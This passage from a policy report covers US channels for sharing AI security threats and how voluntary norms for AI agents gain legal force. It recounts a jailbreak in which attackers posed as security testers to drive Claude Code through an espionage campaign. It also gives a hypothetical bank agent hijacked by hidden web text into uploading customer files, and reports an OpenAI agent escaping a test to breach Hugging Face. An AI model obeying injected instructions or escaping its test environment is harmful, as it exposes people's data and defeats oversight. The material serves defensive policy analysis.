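Four channels, one of them only a proposal, account for most of the American effort.

| Channel | Who sends | What they send | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook (January 2025) | Companies that develop, supply or use AI | Attacks on AI systems, and weaknesses in them | CISA, which passes it to companies and other governments |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (March 2025) | Large AI developers | Flaws in models, threats to them, dangerous capabilities | The other developers |
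| AI-ISAC (proposed July 2025) | AI companies and government | Threats that involve AI | AI companies, agencies and essential services |
| Gold Eagle (July 2026) | AI developers, security companies, essential services | Software flaws, especially those that AI finds | Engineers from government and industry, then the people who fix the software |

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes the channel most like ordinary cybersecurity information sharing. Companies can voluntarily tell CISA about an incident through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group in which the agency and private companies plan defences together. Companies outside the group can report by e-mail. CISA checks the information, removes identifying details, adds what it already knows and shares as much as the sender's Traffic Light Protocol label allows. It may also notify other victims or work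 with companies against the attacker's servers.

The playbook excludes "AI safety topics", such as risks to life, health and property. It also confirms that the 2015 Act's usual definitions apply to information about AI. A hospital could therefore use the channel if an attacker hijacked its scheduling agent, but not if the agent cancelled the wrong appointments by itself. The second failure might harm more patients, and a warning would be just as useful to other hospitals with the same agent.

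The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, covers a much smaller group. According to the NIST slides, members share three types of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and poisoned training data; attempts to break into or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum has no role in mandatory reporting.

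This arrangement has some of the advantages that helped the Conficker volunteers. It has few members, they have similar expertise, and each can use what the others send. A developer that receives a new jailbreak can try it on its own model the same day. However, the banks, airlines and websites where agents act are not parties to the agreement, so a developer may know that hidden text can hijack its model without knowing that this has happened at a bank.

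### Gold Eagle

The newest channel deals with software flaws found by AI models, which can now find them faster than people can fix them. Several companies may also scan the same program and send the same report to its maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and the operators of essential services, with voluntary participation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the clearinghouse to coordinate scans, confirm flaws, and decide which to fix first. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July and said it had already begun collecting vulnerabilities. The Treasury runs it with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

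Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a US group in which leading AI developers and essential services share the flaws they find. The White House would not name the companies involved, according to Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the developers with the most capable models take part.

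Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in a free program that thousands of hospitals use. The developer sends the details to Gold Eagle, where staff check whether the flaw is real and whether anyone has already reported it. Engineers from government and industry then decide how urgent it is. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, explains that Gold Eagle sends selected flaws to VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University has run since 2020. The finder and the program's maintainers can discuss a fix there before anyone publishes the flaw. Hospitals then install the fix.

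The last steps are the hardest to speed up. When attackers exploited a flaw in the logging program Log4j in 2021, CISA and private companies needed months to find and fix the products that contained it (CyberScoop, *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). A hospital that learns of a flaw sooner still has to work out which of its machines contain the faulty code. Experts consulted for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first.

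A company that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle also takes a legal risk. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. When K&L Gates wrote its alert in late July, the government had published no guidance on confidentiality or on how companies could take part. The firm also doubted that a report sent through a university's platform would automatically count as sharing with the federal government under the 2015 Act. The centre at Carnegie Mellon that runs VINCE is a federally funded research body that must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. Those rules should reassure a bank worried about its rivals, but the centre also owes full disclosure to its sponsor, the Defense Department.

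A senior White House official said the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed the 2015 Act and its legal protections, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Gold Eagle can help with some problems in AI agents, such as an ordinary flaw that lets the software around a model accept an expired login token, because the software's maker can issue a fix. It is poorly suited to a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions, because no patch removes that tendency. The developer can only make attacks that exploit it less likely to succeed, and the deployer can only limit what the agent can do.

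### The proposed AI-ISAC

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for an AI-ISAC to share AI-related threat information across essential services. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site.

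Progress on the AI information-sharing center has been slow. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division, said that a draft memo was going through the agencies and that he knew of no completion date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials were still considering how to divide leadership between government and industry. They wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to design the center well enough that companies would not build a parallel group later. Nothing public since then indicates that the center has opened.

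IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), thinks the government should not build a separate ISAC for AI. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use. Nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or malware, because members need someone to assess all the threats together and tell them which matter most. The government can already send AI-related intelligence to existing ISACs, which discuss AI threats, exchange warnings through a national council, and know how an attack on a hospital differs from an attack on a shop.

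The IT-ISAC's position is not surprising, since it would have to compete with a new center for members and attention. Its argument is still strong for attacks that merely use AI. If a criminal uses a model to write a better phishing e-mail, a bank defends against it in much the same way as before. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told CyberScoop it may turn out that "phishing is still phishing", or that AI changes it enough to require new ways of sharing information.

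Supporters of new arrangements start from the fact that many companies use the same few models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, argues in a report that the government should treat AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity, because one attack on a widely used model could spread to many industries at once. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that the designation would bring AI companies free security services and tailored threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, agreed that the most advanced models will one day have this status, perhaps within an existing sector, and predicted that agencies would fight over who leads. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, wants a dedicated center for combining intelligence on AI threats.

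Hijacked agents are the strongest reason for a new arrangement. A bank's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) can warn other banks, but the developer has the model's records, and the attacker may be using the same web page against airlines and insurers. Existing ISACs are divided by industry and the Frontier Model Forum includes only developers, so no one organisation has all the evidence. A small exchange desk connecting the Forum to the ISACs might solve this without creating another membership organisation. It would need a few analysts who can read an agent's logs, agreed rules about what each side may share, and funding that doesn't depend on a single contract. If the desk received more reports than it could handle, the case for a full AI-ISAC would be much stronger.

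### The federal task force

In October 2026 President Trump announced another group, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with essential services, AI companies and civil-society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead, is a vice chair.

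CISA had no visible part in the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts warned the group could have trouble working with the operators of essential services if it left CISA out. Those operators already send CISA their warnings and meet its staff, and the agency controls who joins the ANCHOR-CI councils. The task force could get technical advice elsewhere, but it could not quickly replace these contacts.

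CISA's ability to contribute is now in doubt. More than a thousand employees have left, including experts on AI security, although Andersen insisted that the agency could play a leading role in carrying out the June order, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In May, an industry source said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know who to share threat intelligence with (Axios, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Since then, the government has launched one group under the Treasury and another under the intelligence chief, without clear instructions about which office a utility should call if it discovers a hijacked agent.

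At the task force's 12 November meeting, Michael described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

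EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that the meeting produced no rule and no new legal protection. At its first meeting, the task force had created subcommittees on work with private operators, on incident reporting and response, and on law enforcement. The incident reporting subcommittee will have to keep reporting separate from sharing, or companies will assume that anything they tell the task force may reach the law enforcement subcommittee.

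### Anthropic's espionage case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. It concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state was using the agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attempts succeeded.

The attackers had told the agent it was working for a security firm on legitimate tests, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. The agent searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

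Over the ten days after it noticed the activity, Anthropic investigated, closed the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it detected the activity. The delay mattered less to the victims, who had already been warned, than to organisations that Anthropic had not identified as targets.

Each victim could see only the intrusion into its own systems, while Anthropic could see the same accounts attacking many organisations. No ISAC could have made that connection as easily from its members' reports. But some security researchers criticised Anthropic's public report for omitting network addresses, file hashes and other technical indicators that companies could load into their security software. Anthropic may have shared these details privately. Outsiders also had to rely mainly on Anthropic's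 own description of how much the agent had done, and a developer may benefit commercially if its model seems powerful.

A developer has much less reason to disclose an incident that is its own fault. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal test, and Hugging Face reported that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI and other developers later disclosed a series of similar escapes. According to The Express Tribune, these disclosures often came weeks or months after the escapes, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out. Voluntary sharing may be enough when a developer uncovers espionage, but a duty to report is easier to justify when the developer's own test harms a third party.

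### A bank's agent is hijacked

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses an agent to prepare business-loan files. The agent reads each applicant's documents, visits the applicant's website, and writes a summary for a loan officer. It can also upload documents to outside addresses because the bank sends some documents to property valuers.

At 9:12 on a Tuesday, the agent opens the website of a company that has applied for a loan. The page includes white text on a white background, written as a request from the bank's auditors for recent files from similar applicants. The agent searches the bank's records, uploads 14 other customers' files to the address in the text, and finishes its summary as usual. The loan officer sees nothing wrong. At 11:40, the bank's monitoring software flags the uploads.

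An ordinary warning would contain the page's address and the upload address. Other banks could block both within minutes, which is worth doing. But the attacker can move the text to a new page in minutes too, and can reword it so that no fixed pattern matches. To defend against the method, other organisations need to know how the agent behaved. A fuller warning might look like this:

```
agent:        loan-file assistant, release 4.2
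model:        developer, model name and version on that date
permissions:  read all loan files; open any web page;
              upload to any outside address; cannot make payments
tools used:   web browser, file search, file upload
sequence:     09:12:04  opened the applicant's website
              09:12:15  searched other applicants' files
              09:12:31  began uploading 14 files
              09:13:02  returned to the original task
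trigger:      hidden text posing as a request from auditors
              (attached as a picture)
addresses:    the page; the upload site
repeat tests: the text hijacked the agent in 7 of 10 attempts
marking:      TLP:AMBER
```

The trigger is a picture because many security teams now use AI to read and summarise incoming warnings, and a warning that contained the hidden text as ordinary text could hijack the recipient's own agent. A picture lowers that risk but does not remove it, since some models can read pictures. Recipients should open the attachment only with software that has no access to files or the internet.

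The table compares this warning with an ordinary threat indicator, such as the one for the airline's fake login page.

| Field | Ordinary threat indicator | Warning about the agent | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | The main content | Included, but they soon go out of date | Block them |
| Malicious content | A file's hash | The hidden text | Test its own agent against the same trick |
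| Version | The affected software, if any | Both the agent's release and the model's version | Check whether it uses the same combination |
| Permissions | Usually absent | What the agent could read, change and send | Judge how much damage the trick could do there |
| Sequence of actions | Usually absent | Each step, with its time | Search its logs for the same pattern on other pages |
| Reliability | A confidence score | How often the attack worked in repeat tests | Decide how many tests to run |

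The last row matters because a model may respond differently to the same text each time, whereas checking a file against a known malicious hash always gives the same result. If an attack works 70% of the time, a bank that tests its agent once has a 30% chance of missing the attack and wrongly concluding that the agent is safe. With three independent tests, that chance falls to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%.

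CISA's January 2025 checklist covers much of the information worth sharing about an agent incident. It includes the model's name and version, any agent platform in use, the outside systems the model could reach, the malicious prompt and the model's response, along with the usual network addresses, file hashes and timestamps. It has no separate entry for the sequence of actions the agent took, which is probably the most useful information for detecting the same attack elsewhere. CISA could add this entry in an update.

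Customer privacy limits what the bank can share. Its full log contains 14 applicants' names, accounts and finances, along with whatever the agent copied into its notes. The warning can leave all of this out, since "searched other applicants' files" describes the behaviour without identifying anyone. Before the bank shares the log itself, somebody has to check that no customer's name remains in a file path or a search term, and the log may run to hundreds of pages. The developer might need the actual text to find out why the model followed the page's instructions, so the bank may have to rebuild the attack with invented customers and send that version.

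Trade secrets are harder to remove because some of the useful details are secret. The agent's standing instructions may show how the bank assesses loans, and its list of tools may reveal which suppliers the bank uses. The bank's contract with the developer might also forbid it to publish weaknesses in the model. If the warning names the model and version, other banks can tell whether they are exposed, but an attacker who obtains the warning learns which agents to target next. The bank could send the standing instructions only to the developer and give the other banks only the model version, the agent's permissions and the sequence of actions.

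The worst conflict is between speed and thoroughness. The upload began 27 seconds after the agent opened the page, but the repeat tests might take a day and legal review could take longer. Other lenders' agents may be reading the same page in the meantime. The bank should therefore send the addresses and one sentence about the method as soon as it has confirmed the uploads, then send the rest when it is ready. It could decide in advance which fields its security staff may release without asking a lawyer. The first message would closely resemble an ordinary indicator, for which the 2015 Act offers the clearest protection.

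The bank would still have to send the warning to several places. The financial services ISAC could reach other banks but not the airlines and insurers whose agents read similar pages. CISA could reach those companies if it had the staff to analyse the report. The developer would hear of the incident only if someone told it, and could then alert its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum. Gold Eagle would have little to fix unless the bank also found an ordinary software flaw.

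US banking regulators require a bank to notify them within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred, but the rule mainly covers significant disruption to the bank's operations or services. The theft of fourteen files might not qualify, so the regulators might not learn from these notifications about an attack that could work at hundreds of banks. Voluntary sharing therefore has to cover incidents below the legal threshold.

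### Warnings written by AI

AI could help by turning the bank's log into a draft warning in seconds, stripping out customers' names, and converting the result into the format that other companies' software reads. Small organisations that lack the staff to write warnings would gain the most.

The people who run ISACs are cautious about automation. At a security conference in 2026, Pam Lindemoen of the ISAC for shops and hotels asked how they could deliver warnings faster "without it becoming noise", according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). She said members would lose trust in their ISACs if automation lowered the quality of the warnings. She especially worried that AI analysis would break the "chain of custody", the record of where each piece of information came from and who had handled it. She had seen nothing on the market that people trusted for this. Leaders of the health and financial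 services ISACs agreed that automation could lower the quality of what they send.

Participants in Automated Indicator Sharing complained that its warnings listed harmless addresses and lacked context, even before companies could produce warnings with language models. Models can make this problem worse. In the espionage case Anthropic reported, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. In a warning, the same kind of error could lead hundreds of companies to block a harmless website or search for a break-in that never happened.

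An invented detail could also spread from one warning to another. If a model at one ISAC adds a plausible but false address, and models at two other ISACs repeat it in their summaries, an analyst may mistake the three warnings for independent confirmation. To prevent this, each warning could include a link to the original evidence and labels on the parts a model wrote, so that analysts count original sources instead of summaries. A person should also check any warning with instructions to block something, since a mistake there would harm members most.

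The health ISAC is exploring narrower uses, such as sending alerts faster and collecting public reports for its daily summary. Errors in these uses are easier to catch because readers can check them against the public reports. The health ISAC's president, Denise Anderson, who also chairs the National Council of ISACs, said the council was considering a working group on responsible use of AI.

Anderson also explained why trust depends on people. In the financial ISAC's early days, banks did not want to put their names on what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing. Once members could see who was contributing, they contributed more. In 2012, Iran-linked hackers who were attacking large American banks hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake because it had the same name as one of their targets. Other ISAC members sent staff to help the small bank restart its systems.

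## How voluntary norms for agents gain force

A voluntary norm, such as requiring agents to identify themselves before logging in to someone's account, can become binding in five main ways. Each has worked in another field.

| Route | What makes the norm bind | Precedent | State for agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private gatekeeping | A contract with a company that others depend on | The card industry's security standard | Card networks offer ways to register and check agents that pay |
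| Public purchasing | A condition for selling to government | NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and related rules for suppliers | US agencies have proposed or planned terms for buying AI |
| Regulation | A law that rewards companies for following a standard | EU product safety law | The AI Act's main duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| Liability and insurance | Court judgments and the terms of insurance policies | A 1932 ruling on tugboat radios | Few rulings; some insurers cover agents and others exclude AI |
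| Agreement among governments | National laws that carry out a shared commitment | Rules against money laundering | Joint guidance from five countries; a British proposal to the G20 |

### Card networks and their contracts

Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies issued the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004, and two years later they set up a council to maintain it. The standard's twelve requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks and testing security regularly. The council writes the standard, but the card networks enforce it through a chain of contracts. A network's rules bind the banks that process card payments for shops, and the banks write the standard into their contracts with the shops.

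The chain can be expensive for a shop at the end of it. After criminals broke into the systems of Genesco, a US shoe and hat retailer, in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's two banks more than $13 million. The banks passed the bill to Genesco, which sued Visa to recover the money. Some legislatures have also made the private rule a legal requirement. A 2009 Nevada statute, for example, requires businesses that accept cards to comply with PCI DSS.

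The largest shops undergo an assessment every year, while small ones mostly fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Neither method shows that a shop stays compliant. Verizon, whose staff carry out such assessments, reported that only 27.9% of the organisations it checked in 2019 were still meeting every requirement between assessments. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and by mid-December thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. An annual certificate would be even weaker evidence of compliance for an agent whose developer replaces the model every few months.

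The card networks are now building similar controls for agents. The Trusted Agent Protocol from Visa (2025) helps shops tell approved agents from malicious bots. On the day Visa launched it, Mastercard announced a framework that registers and authenticates agents before any transaction, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Digital Transactions reports that Mastercard and American Express are building signed requests into their agent programmes. Shops can adopt these services, which would resemble PCI DSS if the networks made them a condition for accepting payments from agents.

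The networks have a commercial reason to go further. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many shoppers hesitate to let an agent spend their money. On a panel that Digital Watch recorded in February 2026, Caroline Louveaux of Mastercard said the company had four safeguards for agent payments: verifying the agent, protecting the card details, getting the customer's clear consent to each purchase, and keeping records for settling disputes.

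Some of this is easy to check. In its developer documentation, Mastercard tells shops to test whether their systems enforce the limits on an agent's purchases, reject a purchase outside those limits and verify signatures. Each test has a clear pass or fail. Checking what the customer wanted is harder. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a November banking conference where speakers discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated, since it may see only what the agent spent. In the traveller's case, her bank saw a $240 charge from an airline and could not know that she had asked for 5 June.

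Rival networks are also cooperating. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) describes an alliance of about two dozen companies that wants to standardise how agents get authorisation to pay. A month later, Visa and Mastercard were working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026). *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is moving to whoever decides what the software may do. A common protocol would spare shops from supporting several, but it would also give a few companies much control over which agents can trade.

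Payment rules do not cover agents that never make payments. Most agent requests go to product and search pages, and an agent can cancel a booking or copy a customer's records without paying. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home may be able to register it only through a company that vouches for it. Foreign operators can use payment systems with different rules. Criminals will not register, although the networks can at least decline their payments.

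### Government as a customer

President Obama ordered NIST in 2013 to develop a framework for reducing cyber risks to essential services, and NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014. It organised security work under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The Framework was written for companies to use voluntarily, in whole or in part, but in May 2017 President Trump ordered every federal agency to use it to manage its own risks.

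The 2017 order bound agencies but not their suppliers. From the end of 2017, purchasing contracts required defence suppliers that handled certain sensitive information to follow a more detailed NIST document, Special Publication 800-171. For years, these suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance. In November 2025, about eight years after the requirement took effect, the Defense Department began to phase in contract terms that require formal assessments, with outside assessors for much of the more sensitive work.

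The Framework lists goals and lets each organisation decide how far to pursue them, so compliance is hard to check. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that only two of the nine agencies responsible for essential industries had a method for measuring how widely companies used the Framework. Its flexibility helped it spread, but also means that customers learn very little from a company's statement that it "uses" the Framework.

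For agents, the purchasing route is at an early stage. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a May alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the Defense Department had signalled plans for mandatory cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, and that Congress had told it to draw these from existing documents to the "maximum extent feasible". The alert also reports that the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, had proposed that AI contractors keep all relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data.

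The second term is a good model because it is specific enough for an official to check by asking the contractor for the logs on day 89. Ninety days is also longer than the seven weeks the traveller took to notice her agent's mistake. The proposed clause would not have helped her, since a wrong date is not a security incident and no government data was involved. But a developer that builds longer storage for its government customers could offer it to others at little extra cost.

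Companies that do not want government business can ignore these terms. A volunteer who publishes open-source code signs no contract with the government, though a contractor that builds the code into its product is responsible for it. The terms also do not bind criminals or foreign companies that sell to other governments. They also depend on who is in office, because an administration can usually remove a contract term more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

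### Laws that point to standards

Since 1985 the European Union has written many of its product safety laws in two layers. The law sets a general requirement, for example that toys for small children must not present a choking hazard. A standard gives the details, such as the size of the test cylinder that no loose part may fit inside. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the standard is "harmonised", and products that follow it are legally presumed to meet the law's requirements. Authorities can overturn this presumption only by showing that the product does not meet them.

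A manufacturer may choose another method, but must then prove that the method satisfies the law. The standard is therefore voluntary in form, but ignoring it is costly and risky. The EU's highest court recognised this in 2016, when it ruled that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In 2024, in a case largely about toy standards, the court found an overriding public interest in free access to such standards. That matters for small software developers, who might otherwise have to pay to read rules that affect them.

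The AI Act uses the same method for "high-risk" systems. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards were late. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Companies that make general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including providing documentation to businesses that build on their models.

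The Act's list of high-risk systems depends mainly on what a system is for, although Crowell & Moring write that the Act classes "high-autonomy agents" as high-risk. An agent that books flights is generally not on the list, even if it works alone all day. Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but the travel company would not have this duty.

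The Act also does not require agents to identify themselves to websites. Its transparency rule requires developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. The rule would have applied if the traveller's agent had telephoned a hotel receptionist, but it does not clearly apply when the agent fills in the hotel's online form, because no person is on the other side. A harmonised standard on agent identity would therefore need a new legal requirement for it to support.

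For most of the listed uses, developers assess their own systems, and public authorities can later ask for the evidence. The Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU or whose systems produce results for use there, but a fine is hard to collect from an operator with no office or assets in Europe. Free and open-source systems are exempt from much of the Act unless they fall into a regulated category, such as high-risk use. The exemption spares volunteers a burden that could stop them from publishing code, but a business that adapts the code must work out which duties it has taken on.

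### Courts and insurers

In March 1928, two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. The tugs' owners argued that most tug companies did not supply radios. In 1932 a US appeals court held them liable anyway, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new and available device. US courts still generally treat an industry's customs and standards as evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof.

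A published standard can therefore affect a lawsuit even if nobody agreed to follow it. Suppose a standard said that travel software must write out the month in words, and the travel company had ignored it. The traveller's lawyer could cite this to argue that the company was careless. If the company had followed the standard and something else went wrong, it could cite the standard in its defence. Some legislatures have strengthened this defence. An Ohio law of 2018 protects companies from certain claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to one of the recognised frameworks listed in the law, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

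At least one close precedent comes from travel. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case was simpler than the traveller's, because a single company ran both the chatbot and the airline.

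US regulators have also been unwilling to let companies blame their suppliers. Tang and Saadé cite the Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. They conclude from it that large organisations cannot avoid responsibility by blaming a vendor's design, whatever their contracts say.

Tang and Saadé propose that the parties settle responsibility before they deploy an agent. Contracts would state who pays for each kind of failure, technical controls would keep the agent within agreed bounds and preserve records, and insurance would cover foreseeable failures. They expect behaviour to depend on who bears the losses. If deployers bear them all, they will adopt agents cautiously. If platforms bear them, they may restrict what agents can do. If nobody knows who is responsible, some companies will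 delay using agents and some victims will receive no compensation.

In an invented example, the travel company's agent changes 100,000 bookings a year and gets the date wrong in 50 of them. Each error costs $800 to put right. A screen that asks the customer to confirm the date would cost the company $10,000 a year and catch 40 of the errors. The screen would save the company $32,000 a year in corrections if it pays for its errors, but would only be an expense if travellers pay. Assigning the loss to the company therefore gives it a reason to add the screen without a regulator having to think of it.

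The proposal may leave most of the risk with the party that has the least bargaining power, because a small travel company that rents a model from a large developer usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. The airline and other outsiders never signed the contract. Legislation could limit what the parties may agree to, as it does for many consumer contracts.

Insurers can turn a standard into a practical requirement by refusing to cover anyone who does not meet it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, sells insurance for AI agents alongside audits against its own standard. Other insurers are retreating, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers need records of past losses to set a price, but agents have a short history. The Cooperative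 AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo based on a 2026 workshop, combines liability, insurance and purchasing standards with incident reporting, which could supply some of those records.

A revised European directive treats software as a product for which manufacturers can be liable without proof of carelessness. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It compensates people for injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so a missed flight would not qualify.

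Liability applies most widely in principle, since a victim can sue a company that belongs to no scheme and sells nothing to the government. In practice, the victim has to find out whose agent caused the harm, and the owner has to be within reach of a court and able to pay. A hobbyist may have no money, and a foreign operator or a criminal may never appear in court. A court also checks compliance only after something has gone wrong, using whatever logs remain.

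### Agreements among governments

The rules against money laundering show how governments can give a shared norm force without a treaty. In 1989 the G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force, which published 40 recommendations the following year, including one that banks should identify their customers. The recommendations are not legally binding, but each country writes them into its own law. Experts from other countries evaluate the result, and the task force publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks then become more cautious about dealing with a listed country. Pakistan, for example, passed a series of laws to get off one of the lists and was removed in 2022.

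The task force reported in 2022 that countries had satisfactory laws for 76% of its recommendations, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many countries did not apply them effectively. Governments can check each other's statutes much more easily than they can check what happens inside thousands of banks, and the same would be true of companies that run agents.

Countries have so far agreed only on common advice about agents. On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, and that an organisation's systems refuse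 any agent missing from a trusted registry. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

To illustrate the agencies' concern, the guide describes a company that gives an agent wide access so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks the agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the employee has no authority to order the deletion. The bank in the earlier example made a similar mistake when it let an agent read every loan file and upload documents to any address.

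The guide is voluntary, but it could gain force through the other routes. Crowell & Moring expect it to influence the US government's purchasing terms, and advise companies to keep records showing that they considered the risks it describes. Such records could later help them in court. An auditor can check several of the recommendations, such as whether an agent can delete its own logs. But the agencies write that weaknesses in current testing methods make reliable validation of an agent's overall security "nearly impossible".

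Only five countries took part. A week later, three Chinese government bodies issued their own policy on agents, which sets safety principles while promoting rapid adoption. A common approach between the five countries and China would need a larger forum, and the British government has proposed one.

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

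These aims are for the developers of the most advanced models, and Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction. The aims would affect the model behind a shopping agent more than the company that deploys the agent. The British government said its AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's meeting in Miami. What compliance would involve will be unclear until governments settle those details.

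The G20 includes China and the United States, which gives the proposal a reach that the five-country guide lacks. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. In 2019 its leaders endorsed AI principles that already included transparency and accountability. The compact would add something if it copied what gives the anti-money-laundering recommendations force, which is that outside experts evaluate each country and publish their findings. Even then, a criminal could work from a country that ignored the findings, and governments would have to decide whether to treat a volunteer who releases a model the same as a large company.

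### The argument over binding rules

The case for binding rules now begins with the companies that don't follow voluntary norms. A company that identifies its agent and keeps good logs pays to do so, while a competitor that does neither may get into more websites at lower cost. The careful company can lose customers as a result, whereas a legal duty would impose the same cost on both.

Supporters of early rules can also point to the limits of current safety methods. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in these methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Waiting for voluntary practice to mature makes sense only if mistakes in the meantime are small enough to correct. Early decisions are also hard to reverse. Once millions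 of people use agents that look like ordinary browsers, a law requiring identification will face opposition from those users and from developers.

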